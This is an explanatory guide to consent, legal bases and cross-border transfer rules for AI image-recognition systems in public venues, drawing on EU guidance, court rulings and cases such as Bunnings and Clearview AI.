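# Sending visitors' images abroad: consent and data-transfer rules for AI image recognition in public venues

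## What happens to a visitor's image, and which rules it meets

Stadiums, museums, shopping malls, swimming pools and parks use image-recognition software to analyse pictures of their visitors. The software finds people or objects in a picture and, depending on its purpose, identifies someone, spots a swimmer in trouble or turns a snapshot into a souvenir. Much of it runs on a supplier's servers, which may be in another country, and some of the staff who maintain it may also work abroad. Data-protection law, which governs how organisations may use information about people, therefore affects both whether the venue may capture and analyse the image and whether the image may leave the country. The visitor's consent can matter to both questions, but its role differs between them and from one country to the next.

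The laws share much of their vocabulary. *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* (Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 laws and finds that all of them define personal data as information about a person who is identified or identifiable. A recognisable face on video can meet this definition even if nobody at the venue knows the person's name. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. Ordinarily the venue operator is the controller, and the vendor, the company that supplies the recognition service, is its processor. The vendor may in turn rent computers from a cloud company. Argentina, Australia and Canada have no separate concept of a processor, but all 21 laws provide for a regulator, the public authority that enforces the law.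 A transfer means sending personal data to a recipient in another country, or letting that recipient see it from there.

### One frame, step by step

A frame from a camera above a stadium turnstile is only a picture when it is captured. Guidelines 05/2022 on facial recognition, from the European Data Protection Board, through which the European Union's national regulators issue common guidance, notes that a camera can film faces all day without recognising anybody. Recognition takes software, and the first program to handle the frame usually performs detection, which means marking the regions that contain a person or a face. Detection doesn't identify anyone, but it is enough to follow somebody around a building. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, sells a service called Rekognition that tracks people through a video even when their faces are out of view, according to the *Amazon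 Rekognition FAQs*.

Detection is the first step at which the image may cross a border. If detection runs on a chip in the camera or on a server in the building (on-site processing), the frame can stay in the venue. If it runs in the cloud, the frame or the whole video stream leaves the venue, and also the country if the data centre is abroad.

Some services stop at detection. Others crop out the face and use a neural network to turn it into a face template, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two photographs of the same person. A template used to identify someone is biometric data, which most laws protect more strictly than an ordinary picture. The system then compares the new template either with one stored template, to check that the person using a season ticket is its holder, or with every template on a list, to find out whether the person at the gate is on it. Each comparison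 produces a probability, and the system treats the pair as a match if the probability exceeds a threshold that the user or the developer sets.

The match threshold matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in 100,000 for each comparison, and a club checks 40,000 spectators against a list of 1,000 banned people. That makes 40 million comparisons and about 400 false alerts in an evening. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more banned people. So somebody has to review the alerts and, when the system malfunctions, the frames that caused the problem.

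An image can also cross a border when someone abroad views it remotely. A venue in Lisbon may keep all its servers there, for example, while a vendor's engineer opens the images from another continent. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) treat both this kind of remote access and storage in a foreign cloud as transfers, provided that the other conditions for a transfer are met. This includes access where the data only appears on a screen during support or troubleshooting. A venue operator that asks only where the servers are can therefore miss a transfer.

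After the alert, the system stores the frame, the template, the record of the match, or all of them. Where the template is stored matters for the duty to build data protection into a system's design, as well as for export. In May 2024 the Board issued an opinion on face recognition for airport passengers. One of its scenarios, listed in Riehle's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*, keeps the template on the passenger's own device. Two others put the templates on a central airport server or in a cloud under the airline's control. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB opinion on facial recognition in airports* reports that the Board found both incompatible with the design duty, particularly because less invasive measures were available. The opinion concerns airports, but a stadium gate poses much the same problem.

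The third crossing is the easiest to overlook because it serves the vendor, which may keep customers' images to improve its own products. AWS's *Opt out of use of your content for service improvement* states that, unless the customer opts out, its AI services may use customer content for purposes such as debugging and model training, and may store it for that use outside the region where the customer uses the service. Tech Monitor, reporting on an earlier opt-out tool, named Rekognition among the services that did this by default. Under AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*, opting out also deletes the copies a service had kept for improvement, but it does not undo any training that has already used them. A venue operator that chooses a data centre in its own country may therefore still have images stored abroad because nobody changed a setting. Such reuse also complicates the parties' roles,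 because a vendor that trains a model for its own purposes is deciding why the data is used, which is a controller's decision.

The European Data Protection Board, in its Recommendations 01/2020, tells anyone who sends data abroad to start by mapping all their transfers, though it concedes that this can be difficult. It also asks them to check that they send no more data than the purpose requires. For a camera system, that may mean sending an alert instead of the footage.

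### Four kinds of service

Not every service runs every step, but face matching at gates does. The law firm Orrick's *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025) describes venues using it to shorten queues, speed up the collection of food orders and pick out people whom security staff are looking for. In a 2024 class action, plaintiffs alleged that one sports venue had scanned more than 100,000 visitors since 2021, checked them against a database and shared the data with an outside software supplier, in breach of New York City law. Such a system would normally move data along the alleged path, from gate to database to vendor.

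Safety and behaviour detection looks for events such as a motionless body in a pool, a fall on an escalator or a crowd becoming too dense. It needs no face template, so the stricter rules on biometric data may not apply. But it continuously films everyone in range, which in a pool includes children in swimwear. A frame sent outside the building for analysis can show recognisable people even if the software doesn't try to identify them.

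At an AI photo attraction, visitors step up to a booth one at a time, and a generative model, a program that produces new images, makes a picture of them dressed as a Roman senator or aged by forty years. The visitor knows about the picture and wants it, so consent is far easier to ask for than at a turnstile. But the visitor may not know that the booth sends the photograph to a model in another country, or how long the company there keeps it.

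The fourth kind uses no venue camera. A museum's app may invite visitors to photograph an object and ask questions about it, then send the photograph to a cloud model for the answer. It can be unclear who is sending the image abroad. The European Data Protection Board considers that a person who discloses their own data directly to a foreign company makes no transfer in the legal sense, because only a controller or processor can be the exporter. That reasoning fits a selfie sent straight from the phone to the foreign company, but it fits badly when the photograph first passes through the museum's server or shows strangers who disclosed nothing.

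### Two permissions, not one

Whatever the service, permission to capture and analyse an image is separate from permission to send it abroad. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs both. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) interpret it as setting a two-step test. First, the use of the data needs a legal basis (a ground in law that permits it) and must comply with the rest of the regulation. Second, the transfer must meet the rules in the regulation's separate chapter on transfers.

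Scanning a visitor's face and sending the image abroad must each be lawful separately. A visitor who agrees to a face scan at the cloakroom has not agreed to have the image sent to an engineer overseas. The Board gives the example of a company that collects customers' data to deliver goods and is bought, years later, by a foreign firm that wants to send the data to another company outside the EU. If the company relies on consent for that transfer, it has to ask again, because the old consent covered only deliveries. A venue that signs up with a foreign vendor after selling its season tickets would be in a similar position. Images may be sent freely to a vendor in a country that the European Commission has officially found to protect personal data well enough, but that finding does not make the scan lawful if the venue had no legal basis for scanning faces.

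Many GDPR rules still apply after a visitor has validly consented at the first step. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) make this point in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, and describe the GDPR as sceptical of consent, especially when it is offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Companies must also vet their service providers and limit by contract what those providers do with the data. On this account, a venue operator still has these duties towards its vendor after a visitor has signed a consent form.

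### Three ways for a law to treat consent to a transfer

Countries differ most clearly at the second step. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues documented these differences in a study published in July 2026. They started with the G20 economies except Russia, then added Luxembourg and seven countries that had been guests at G20 summits. They interviewed data-protection lawyers, officials and academics, and kept 70 of the 74 interviews. Separately, they coded 21 laws, counting the EU as one jurisdiction, by whether each requirement was present, partly present or absent. They left the United States out of this part because it has no general federal data-protection law, although several states regulate face scans.

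All 21 laws accept consent as a legal basis for using personal data, and all allow transfers abroad under certain conditions. The conditions vary, and no single transfer mechanism appears in more than 11 of the laws. Ten accept consent as an ordinary ground for sending data abroad, and seven accept it only as an exception. Egypt is counted among the seven because the researchers could not determine which group it belonged to and chose the stricter reading. Mexico is a partial case, because the sender has to inform people of the transfer but does not need their agreement. Canada, China and India fall in neither group.

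| How the law treats consent to a transfer | Examples | What consent achieves | What the sender normally relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | European Union; also the United Kingdom, Turkey and Chile | Can permit a transfer if it is explicit and follows a warning about the risks, where no regular route is in place | An official finding that the destination is adequate, or safeguards such as standard contractual clauses (officially approved contract terms that bind the recipient) |
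| Ordinary route | Brazil, Colombia | Can support regular transfers | Consent or another route that the law provides |
| Not enough alone | China | May be necessary, but does not by itself open the border | An official mechanism, such as a standard contract, in addition to any consent |

The examples in the first two rows follow the study's coding. One interviewee said that under their own country's law, in contrast to the GDPR, consent was "not an exceptional hypothesis, so you could use consent regularly". China's row is strict because its statute, outside certain exemptions, requires an official mechanism as well as any consent. The coding alone is not enough to establish this, since Canada and India are also outside both groups and a country may be absent for several reasons.

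The study also shows that the reason for keeping permission to use data separate from permission to send it abroad goes beyond legal doctrine, since the same country can be strict about one and relaxed about the other. In Chile, consent is the normal basis for using personal data but only an exceptional ground for sending it abroad. In Brazil, consent is one of several legal bases for using data domestically and an ordinary route for transferring it abroad. Inferring either country's transfer rule from how much it relies on consent domestically would therefore give the wrong answer.

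Experts' impressions were also unreliable. Of the 70 interviewees, 26 described their country's transfer rules as similar to the GDPR's, but the researchers found differences when they read the statutes. The researchers' coding also calls for some caution, because it started from the GDPR, was not intended as a legal assessment of each law, and reflects the laws as they stood between 2025 and early 2026. Their list of statutes gives Azerbaijan and Indonesia the same title and number, which appears to be a mistake. The counts are good evidence that the laws differ, but weaker evidence of what any one law requires of a particular venue.

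Of the 21 laws, 13 require a privacy notice to name the recipients of the data or the kinds of recipient, and only seven require it to mention international transfers. In many countries, a sign at the entrance could therefore meet the notice rules and accurately tell visitors that cameras are analysing them without saying that the analysis happens abroad.

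## Checking whether identifiable images need to leave the venue

The easiest way for a venue operator to comply with the transfer rules is to make no transfer. The rules apply only when personal data reaches someone in another country, so they don't apply if the images stay at the venue or if nobody can identify a visitor from what leaves it. An operator should check whether either is possible before it drafts a consent form or negotiates a contract, because this often depends on where one program runs, which is easier to change before the vendor installs the system. The rules on capturing images still apply, though. Regulators have applied them to images that nobody recorded and to faces that a computer held for a few milliseconds.

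### Five ways to send less

An operator can choose among five designs, or combine them.

| Design | What still leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| On-site processing | Alerts, fault logs and anything that a support engineer opens from abroad | The operator has to house, secure and update the equipment, which may only have room for a smaller and less accurate model |
| Blurring faces before upload | Bodies, clothes, surroundings and every face that the blurring program misses | Face matching becomes impossible, and the venue has one more program to test |
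| Sending only counts or outlines | Totals, or moving figures with a time and a place | The vendor can't see what caused a false alarm |
| Face templates on visitors' own phones | Nothing, if the gate makes the comparison itself | Visitors have to enrol, those without a phone need another entrance, and the system can't look for banned people |
| Hosting in the same country | Whatever foreign staff can open, and any copies the vendor keeps elsewhere | The operator has fewer vendors to choose from |

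On-site processing suits face matching and safety alerts. It suits an AI photo attraction less well, since a generative model may need more computing power than a booth can hold. Much of the cost of on-site processing comes after opening day. If someone moves a camera or changes the lighting and the system starts raising false alarms, the vendor's quickest way to find out why is to look at the frames that caused them. If the vendor's engineers work abroad, those images still leave the venue. The operator can instead pay for an engineer's visit, or re-enact the scene with employees who agree to be filmed, but either takes longer than sending the footage.

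Blurring will miss some faces, because the program has to find a face before it can blur it, and it can fail to find one that is in profile, under a hat or half hidden behind another person. If it missed one face in 200, and a shopping mall with 20,000 visitors a day uploaded a single frame of each, a hundred recognisable faces would still leave the venue every day. A real system would upload many frames of each visitor. How much blurring reduces accuracy depends on the task. It makes little difference to fall detection or to most pool cameras, which, according to the WIRH's *Guidance* (2023), work from body shape, size and trajectory.

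Software that sends outlines marks a person's head, shoulders, elbows and knees as points and joins them into a moving stick figure. Sending only counts removes the figure too, and is the safest option provided the counts aren't too detailed. An hourly total at a museum entrance identifies nobody, but a record of one woman over 65 at 9:05 may well identify the only visitor in the building, at least to the staff on duty.

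Hosting images in the same country changes the least, because they can still go abroad through remote access or in the copies a vendor keeps to improve its service. An operator that chooses this design for legal reasons needs a contract in which the vendor lists the countries from which anyone can open an image.

### Where to keep a face template

Regulators have compared storage designs most closely for airports, in the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), which the French regulator requested. The opinion covers four checkpoints, which Riehle lists as security, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounge access, and tests each design against the GDPR's rules on storage limits, security and data protection by design. It doesn't decide whether airports have a legal basis for scanning faces, and it isn't about sending data abroad.

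The Board found that a design could comply if the template stays on the passenger's own device, or if it is kept in a central store that only a key held by the passenger can open. In the central designs it rejected, the airport or the airline controls both the templates and the means of reading them. Balajawahar (2024) summarises the Board's concerns about central storage, which are that the company may start using the templates for purposes it did not announce and so track people, or that an outsider may gain access. The iris-scanning service World uses another design, which splits each biometric code among several holders so that none of them has the whole code.

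The opinion's point about necessity may be the most awkward one for stadiums. No EU-wide rule requires airports to check that the name on a boarding pass matches the name on an identity document. In a statement quoted by Passenger Terminal Today, the Board said that where no such check is required, a biometric check would be "an excessive processing of data". Many turnstiles only check that a ticket is valid. By the Board's reasoning, a club that adds face recognition to such a turnstile is adding an identity check, and has to justify that first.

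Regulators have since acted against airports. In September 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the operator of Milan's Linate airport to stop its face-boarding service, which stored passengers' templates centrally. That November Spain's authority fined Aena, which runs most Spanish airports, about €10 million for introducing face recognition without adequately assessing the risks.

The European Commission has proposed a change that would favour templates on phones. *Changes to GDPR Article 9* (Tsuiman, 2025), a letter from the identity-checking company Veriff to Estonia's justice ministry, quotes the draft. It would permit the use of biometric data to confirm someone's identity where the data, or the means needed for the check, is under that person's "sole control". Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data-protection authorities welcomed the idea in their opinion on the package,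 but wanted the text to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive checks where that is reasonable. The exception would cover a season-ticket holder who unlocks a gate with a template on their own phone, but not a search for banned people, which has to use a list that the club controls.

### When an image identifies someone

Under EU law, whether a blurred frame, outline or template still identifies someone depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, directly or indirectly, including by singling them out. Those means may belong to the controller or to somebody else. Whether they are reasonably likely to be used depends on how much time and money identification would take with the available technology. The EU's highest court has added that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

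Venues often have the means to identify people in their images. A frame from a turnstile camera shows a face and has a timestamp, and the club can look up which season ticket opened the gate at that second. The court has held that data also identifies a person if the holder has a legal way to get the missing information from someone else, and that data which identifies nobody can become personal when the holder passes it to someone who has the means to identify people. For example, most people can't identify a boat's owner from a picture of its registration number, but anyone with access to the register can.

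In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the EU data-protection supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data, which nobody can link to a person without additional information that is kept separately, is always personal data simply because that information exists. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had taken charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later asked its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the name on each comment with a random code that only the SRB could link to the name, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and the SRB replied that what Deloitte received was not personal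 data.

The Court held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The comments remained personal for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding while the comments were under its control, and if the coding in fact prevented it from identifying the writers by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. But this didn't excuse the missing notice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data and is judged from the controller's point of view, whether or not the data is personal for the recipient. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. It was interpreting the regulation that binds EU institutions, but that regulation shares its definitions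 with the GDPR, and courts are meant to read the two alike.

A vendor could easily read too much into this. The SRB kept the key that identified the author, whereas a photograph sent to a vendor includes the face that identifies the person. Removing the name from a clear image does little, because the vendor can still compare the image with photographs online. A face template has much the same weakness, because anyone with the same software and a photograph of the person can make another template and compare the two.

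Outlines are closer to the SRB's comments. The venue can use the time stamp to match a stick figure to its own recordings, so the figure is personal data for the venue. A vendor without access to the recordings may have no way to tell whose figure it is. Even then, the venue's privacy notice has to name the vendor or the kind of company it is. It is less certain whether the transfer rules apply to such an export, because the Court was ruling on a privacy notice. The European Data Protection Board intervened in the case to warn that the lower court's approach could let pseudonymised data go abroad without restriction. The Court answered that data must count as personal whenever it can't be ruled out that a later recipient has the means to identify people. An operator relying on the ruling therefore has to know who else will receive the outlines after the vendor.

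### The proposal to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have been personal under the new text even if somebody could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data-protection authorities objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who as European Data Protection Supervisor had brought the SRB appeal, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

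The member states also rejected the new definition. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* covers a draft from February 2026 that had already dropped it. By September they were working on a narrower rule. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that this rule left the general definition unchanged and provided that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. That is close to what the Court had already decided.

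The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although the German objections that Rudl (2026) describes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only once Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until they finish, the existing definition applies, together with the 2025 ruling. An operator who signs a contract this winter based on the Commission's draft would be relying on a text that the member states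 have already rejected.

### Three claims of anonymity

Vendors and operators often call a system anonymous when they mean only that it stores no pictures, isn't meant to identify people, or deletes faces immediately.

V-Count sells visitor counters, and its customers include the Royal Academy of Arts in London and the Munch Museum in Oslo. The company told The Art Newspaper that its sensors determine visitors' gender and age without any need to "capture, record, store or transfer any video or image data", so that it never captures personal data. V-Count says it supplies hourly or daily statistics, and it is plausible that these contain no personal data, since a total for an afternoon doesn't identify anyone. The claim that the sensors capture none is harder to accept, because a sensor can't estimate a person's age without taking some reading of that person. A coarse depth map may identify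 nobody, but a sensor that analyses a picture and then discards it has still captured an image, however briefly. It isn't clear from V-Count's statement which kind of reading its sensors take.

V-Count also doesn't disclose where its servers are. Their location wouldn't matter under the transfer rules if they received only true totals, but an operator that can't verify this would want to know where they are.

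The Catalan data-protection authority dealt with the second kind of claim in 2022. A city council wanted software that could recognise a drowning swimmer from images of the sea. To train it, the developer needed many recordings of bathers, which the council planned to make at one beach between July and October. After that, the system would monitor the sea in real time without recording. The council argued that the bathers could not be identified because the software used only their movements and behaviour in the water.

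The authority, APDCAT (2022), disagreed. However the software processed the images, the cameras could capture recognisable bathers, as well as boats and jet skis with registration numbers. Live viewing without recording still counts as using personal data, and so does capturing an image that an automated system anonymises afterwards. The authority concluded that the council had no power to install the system, because Spanish law largely reserves the filming of public streets for the police and the authority extended equivalent protection to beaches. It also didn't regard sea rescue as one of the crime-prevention purposes for which the police may film.

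That last step depends on Spanish law and on the beach being a public space, so it doesn't carry over directly to an indoor pool. The reasoning about capture applies more widely because it rests on the GDPR's own definitions. The authority also said that data-protection law would not rule out a system that never captures images of identifiable people. For a rescue system, that would mean choosing a sensor or viewing distance that leaves nobody recognisable in the captured images. Blurring in the camera's software would not avoid the rules on capture, since it happens after the image is taken, but it could still keep recognisable faces from going abroad.

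The third claim went furthest in the courts. Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, used face matching in more than 60 shops between 2018 and 2021. King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* describes the system. Cameras filmed everyone who came in, and software turned each face into a template and compared it with a list of repeat offenders and others Bunnings considered a threat. The processing took place in the working memory of a server in the shop. If there was no match, the system deleted the data after 4.17 milliseconds on average. Bunnings argued that it had therefore never collected information about the customers who didn't match.

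Australia's Privacy Commissioner rejected the argument in October 2024. According to Clifford Chance's *Facing a reckoning* (2024), she reasoned that Bunnings must have collected the information if it had to delete it. She found that Bunnings had needed consent and hadn't obtained it. She imposed no fine but ordered the company to stop and to publish a statement about its failures.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision and won on the main issue. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) report in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that on 4 February 2026 the tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that the company had collected sensitive information, even if only briefly. It set aside her finding on consent because an exception applied. Klimt and colleagues say this was the exception for serious threats to health or safety, while King & Wood Mallesons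 put more weight on the one for dealing with unlawful activity. The tribunal upheld her findings that Bunnings had not told customers enough and had not carried out a proper risk assessment. A sign at the entrance warning that video surveillance "may include facial recognition" was not enough.

Bunnings had argued that its fast deletion meant the law did not apply. The tribunal rejected that argument but counted the deletion in Bunnings' favour when it considered whether the intrusion was proportionate. The data existed for only a few milliseconds in a local server's memory, which left very little for a thief or a curious employee to take, and both sides agreed that nobody could rebuild a face from it. For a venue operator, on-site processing can likewise remove the transfer and strengthen the case for the scan, but the operator still needs a lawful ground for scanning.

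The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) did not appeal the Bunnings ruling, but its *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* calls it "a useful case study, rather than a green light". The tribunal relied on facts that few museums or pools could match, including very large shops that sell axes and drills. The OAIC has since revised its guidance, and the tribunal will hear a similar case about the retailer Kmart in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. In New Zealand, where Bunnings also has shops, the law firm Buddle Findlay expects the same answer on whether images deleted almost instantly have been collected. Its article *When A Millisecond Matters* treats such deletion as a safeguard, but one that still leaves a collection under the country's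 privacy law and its 2025 code on biometrics.

### How local designs end up sending images abroad

Two mistakes account for much of the gap between what a venue's diagram shows and what its system does. (The examples here are invented, but the arrangements are ordinary.)

A museum in Vienna keeps its recordings on its own server and tells visitors that the images never leave the building. But its support contract gives the vendor's engineers on another continent a login so they can investigate faults at night. Remote viewing can count as a transfer, so the museum may need a legal route for it, and its statement to visitors is wrong. The login also weakens any claim that the vendor receives only anonymous outlines, because an engineer who can open the recordings can match an outline to a face. The vendor can therefore undo the protection and fails the Court's first condition in the SRB case.

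The museum could keep the engineer's login disabled until museum staff enable it for a specific fault, and blur the images by default. This would slow repairs somewhat when a camera fails overnight. If the engineer needs to see faces, the museum is better off disclosing the transfers and arranging them properly than promising that it makes none.

The other mistake is to blur faces only after the images have left the venue. For example, a shopping mall buys a service that blurs every face, and the vendor's brochure truthfully says that it stores only blurred images. But the blurring program runs on the vendor's server abroad, so the camera sends the original frames there. Recognisable faces therefore cross the border, and the vendor briefly holds them. Under the Catalan opinion and the Bunnings ruling, the short duration is very unlikely to excuse this. The operator can avoid the problem by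 running the program on the camera or on a small computer in the building. This is cheap if the operator asks for it at the start, but may be impossible if the vendor offers the service only from its own cloud.

An operator can check where images are analysed by unplugging the venue's internet connection. If the system stops detecting people, the analysis is happening somewhere else. If detection continues, the operator should reconnect the system and log outgoing traffic for a week, including at least one support session. Counts and alerts use very little data, so a steady stream of many gigabytes to an address abroad almost certainly contains images.

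## Working out whose law applies and whether a transfer takes place

If images leave the venue, the operator has to establish which country's law governs them and whether that law treats the movement as a transfer. The location of the servers does not determine either point, and images can be sent overseas without a transfer in the legal sense.

### The law of the place where the visitor stands

The law of the country where visitors are filmed normally protects them, whatever their nationality. EU law protects a Japanese tourist in a Lisbon stadium, but normally only Japanese law protects a Portuguese tourist in a Tokyo shopping mall.

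The law of the country where the venue is located usually applies, mostly because the operator is there too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains in *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* that the regulation applies if either of two criteria is met. Under the "establishment" criterion, it covers any use of personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. A stadium is an establishment, so a club can't avoid the GDPR by renting servers in Singapore. The "targeting" criterion covers organisations without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Some other countries have similar rules: Brazil's law covers data collected from anyone who is in Brazil at the time, and China's extends to companies abroad that analyse the behaviour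 of people in China.

Under the establishment criterion, the GDPR can also apply to the processing of images from venues outside Europe, which those venues may not expect. A French vendor that analyses images for a shopping mall in Dubai has to follow the GDPR's rules for processors, even if the mall's visitors have never been to Europe. The EDPB treats the return of the data to the mall as a transfer, because a processor in the EU is sending it to a controller outside the EU.

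Tourists' own apps are a partial exception. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Final Guidelines On GDPR ExtraTerritoriality* notes that capturing the data of non-EU people on holiday in the EU probably doesn't meet the GDPR's targeting criterion. An American photo app aimed only at Americans may fall outside the GDPR when a visitor from Chicago uses it in a Paris museum. EU law still covers the museum's own cameras when they record that visitor.

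A vendor with no office in the EU will have duties under its contract with the venue operator, but only the operator can enforce them. A regulator can act against the vendor only if the GDPR applies directly to the vendor, which usually depends on whether its software monitors people's behaviour. Regulators and courts have addressed that question mainly in cases about Clearview AI.

### Clearview AI

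Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from public websites, turns each face into a template and sells searches of the database. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the database holds tens of billions of images, and the clients work in national security or criminal law enforcement. A client uploads an image of a face and receives similar images and related data. The company has no presence in the United Kingdom and no British police clients, as DAC Beachcroft notes, which makes it a hard test of territorial reach. If European law applies to Clearview, it should apply more easily to a vendor whose software analyses live pictures from a European shopping mall.

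The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 for building the database without a legal basis and failing to inform the people in it. It also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview replied that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. But it never lodged a formal objection, so it lost the right to appeal. The fine is final, but no Dutch court has examined whether the regulator had jurisdiction.

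The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's wording on this point when it left the EU, and has tested it in a case against Clearview. In May 2022 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities were within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law regulates. It relied on an exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law, which applied, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), because of Clearview's foreign state clients.

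The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that member states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company doesn't benefit from it merely because its clients perform state functions. On territorial scope it agreed with the lower tribunal's result and gave a broad reading of the law:

- Monitoring behaviour doesn't require a person to be watching. It can include collecting, sorting and storing data automatically so that somebody may later profile an individual with it.
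- A company also comes under the law if its work is only "related to" monitoring that another controller carries out.

A foreign vendor whose software tracks shoppers around a mall or matches faces at a gate would very likely meet this test, even if only the venue sees the results. Pool cameras are a harder case, because software that raises an alarm over a motionless body and keeps no data on individual swimmers profiles nobody. Its foreign vendor may therefore have only contractual duties.

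Clearview has appealed, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The exclusion for state activities matters little to vendors whose clients are museums and football clubs. But Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company also denies monitoring anyone's behaviour. If it wins on that point, many foreign vendors with no British office could be beyond the British regulator's direct reach. If Clearview loses, the case will continue, because the Upper Tribunal sent it back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine should stand.

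A final judgment wouldn't guarantee payment either. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because it had not complied. Clearview has no European office whose bank account a bailiff could freeze, and American courts don't generally enforce another country's fines. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In Australia, where a tribunal had confirmed that the privacy law applied to Clearview, the Privacy Commissioner decided in August 2024 not to spend more resources on the case.

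A regulator that can't collect from a vendor can still fine the vendor's local customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned in 2024 that Dutch organisations using the service could also expect heavy fines. A venue operator has premises, ticket income and a local registration, so it is easier to pursue than a vendor that has none of these. Operators therefore have good reason to check, before signing, whether a foreign vendor has a company in the EU or has at least appointed the EU representative that the GDPR generally requires of firms it covers through targeting.

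### When sending an image abroad is a transfer

The GDPR doesn't define a transfer. The EDPB filled the gap with three conditions, all of which have to be met:

1. A controller or processor, the exporter, is subject to the GDPR for the use of the data in question.
2. The exporter discloses the data, or makes it available in some other way, to a different controller or processor, the importer.
3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the GDPR also applies to the importer.

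Creating an account or giving someone a password can be enough to make data available. The table applies the conditions to six common venue set-ups.

| Set-up | Is it a transfer? | Why | What the operator should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The venue sends images to a vendor abroad | Yes | A separate company in another country receives the data | That a legal route for the transfer exists before the first upload |
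| The venue sends images to a vendor's local subsidiary, which passes them to its foreign parent | Yes, when the parent gets them | Companies in one group can be separate parties | Which subcontractors and group companies can see the images |
| Foreign support staff view images on the venue's local servers | Yes, if they work for a separate company abroad | An image on a screen abroad is available abroad | Who employs the staff and where they work |
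| The venue stores images in a local data centre owned by a foreign company | No, as long as nobody abroad has access | The company that receives the images is in the EU | Whether foreign law could force the owner to hand images over |
| A visitor uploads their own photograph directly to a foreign app | No | The visitor is not a controller or processor, so there is no exporter | Whether the photograph really goes straight to the app |
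| A vendor keeps clips to improve its own product | Yes, if the clips go to a company abroad | The vendor is acting as a controller, and the venue's contract for a processor doesn't cover that use | Whether the contract and the settings forbid it |

The Board's examples resolve most of these set-ups, but several have practical complications. When a local subsidiary passes images to its parent, the subsidiary is the exporter and has to arrange the legal route for the transfer. The venue remains responsible, and could be liable, because the subsidiary is acting on its behalf. A venue that contracts with a company in Dublin or Amsterdam therefore still has to ask where the images go next.

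Whether remote access from abroad counts as a transfer depends on who employs the person viewing the data. The Board gives the example of George, who works for a Polish company and opens its database from his laptop on a business trip. This isn't a transfer, since George is part of the company. By the same logic, a theme-park operator could watch its cameras from a control room in another country without making a transfer, if the same legal entity runs both. If a sister company runs the control room, it is a transfer. The Board adds that an employer like George's still has to consider the risks abroad, such as access by a foreign government, and may have to conclude that the work can't lawfully be done there.

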